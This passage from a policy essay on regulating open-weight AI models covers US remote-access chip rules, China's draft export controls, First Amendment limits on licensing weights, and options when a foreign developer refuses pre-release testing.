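The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously said the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it this authority. The department is taking comments until 18 January 2027. Meanwhile, most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need licences, no matter who will use them.

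The controls may slow a Chinese developer's next model, but they don't encourage the developer to accept an evaluation, because they apply whether or not it does. The Commerce Department could change that by granting licences more readily to developers that let someone test their models before release. Alibaba, for example, would have something to gain. By May the department had approved 75,000 advanced chips for the company, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. But under a proposal in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, companies could never sell China the most advanced chips or let it use them remotely. If it passed, the government could no longer offer those chips in return for testing.

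### China's draft export controls

China may restrict its own developers. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Shivam counts 23 that relate to AI in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. For large models, the criteria include $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through an API or website, so a developer could keep selling foreigners access to its best model but might need permission to give them the weights.

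Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government considers the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says registration covers licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. Having to register transfers could make it harder for a Chinese developer to relocate by selling itself to a foreign company. It is less clear whether posting free weights counts as an export, although an open licence to the whole world looks a lot like licensing abroad.

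The consultation closed on 15 November. Thorbecke reads the draft in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Webster (2026) had argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

If the final rules cover open releases, they could do more than any American law to stop Chinese developers publishing dangerous weights. But officials could grant or refuse a licence for reasons that have little to do with safety. ChinaTalk describes the list of controlled exports as a source of leverage over other countries. Foreign businesses and universities would keep the models they have already downloaded but might not get later ones.

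### First Amendment limits

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

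An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are built from human expression and have a good claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, but the government would find it harder to show that blocking one model would help much if similar ones were available.

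*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these protections might be. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to block a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the law did not protect the film. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October comes fairly close to this, since the government would have to ask a judge to halt a model. The Senate draft would let the government block a model first and leave the developer to sue.

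A foreign developer would have a weaker claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, which the court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about foreign political mail. Hugging Face or an American researcher could therefore challenge a government ban on Moonshot's weights even if Moonshot could not. The government has much more freedom in deciding what it buys, so procurement rules carry less legal risk than a ban.

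### A foreign developer refuses evaluation

If a foreign developer with 100,000 American users refuses to let anyone test its next model before release, CAISI can still download the weights afterwards and test them. If CAISI finds nothing serious, the government has no good reason to punish the American users for the developer's refusal. If it finds the model dangerous, the government has to decide whether to order hosts to remove it.

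MacCarthy would order these developers to participate. Gomes warns that if people have no supervised alternative, restrictions push them towards informal channels and foreign providers, where their activity is less visible. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160m worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. This evidence is about chips and office software, not open weights, and it shows that some people evade restrictions but not how many are deterred.

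MacCarthy's comparisons have a similar weakness. He notes that governments still ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break these laws. But guns are hard to make and hide, while weights are files that anyone can copy, like the films people still share illegally.

To compare the two positions, suppose that 100 of the users intend harm, of whom 60 use American hosts and 40 run their own copies.

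| Policy | Harmful users stopped | Harmful users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts take no action | 0 | 100 |
| Hosts monitor use, and catch half of their harmful users | 30 | 70 |
| Hosts drop the model, and half of their harmful users give up | 30 | 70 |

With these numbers, monitoring stops as many harmful users as a ban, and harmless users keep the model. If hosts could catch only one harmful user in ten, monitoring would stop six people, while a ban would still stop 30. A ban therefore makes more sense when misuse is hard to spot and the possible harm is very large. Neither policy affects the 40 who run their own copies.

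MacCarthy and Gomes disagree less than their titles suggest. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, and Gomes accepts that a restriction does less damage when people have an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Gomes is more worried about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so organisations elsewhere may have few options if they lose access to open weights. He would prefer to build safeguards into chips that make it possible to verify what the chips are running, but he acknowledges that this would not cover the many ordinary chips already in use.

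The threat of a ban might also persuade the developer to accept a test. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. If the developer earned $20m a year from American customers and an evaluation cost it $6m, it would probably agree. But if most of its American users ran free copies on Amazon's servers, it might earn only $2m a year from America and refuse. The threat is therefore strongest against developers with a lot of American revenue, who may not have the most American users.

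### Agreements between governments

Developers might be more willing to take a test if several governments accepted the same one. If five countries each required a $2m evaluation that took three weeks, a developer would spend $10m and, doing them one after another, about three and a half months. Under mutual recognition, it would spend $2m and three weeks. A Chinese developer that distrusts CAISI could also choose an evaluator elsewhere. The countries would have to agree on a minimum standard, or developers would go to the most lenient evaluator.

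No government appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation of an open-weight model. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 comes closest. It shows that two evaluators can work together and publish a shared result, but it didn't relieve Moonshot of any legal duty.

MacCarthy hoped that talks between the United States and China would lead to joint controls on dangerous models, and pointed out that their police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He also argued that the United States weakened its position by exempting open models from its review, which left it with less to offer China in return for cooperation. Axios reported that on 25 September the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November.

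Neither government appears to have announced any commitment on open weights as a result. China proposed its export controls three weeks after the September announcement, but did so unilaterally. The incident channel could help the two countries respond to an attack that used an open model, though by then neither could withdraw the weights.
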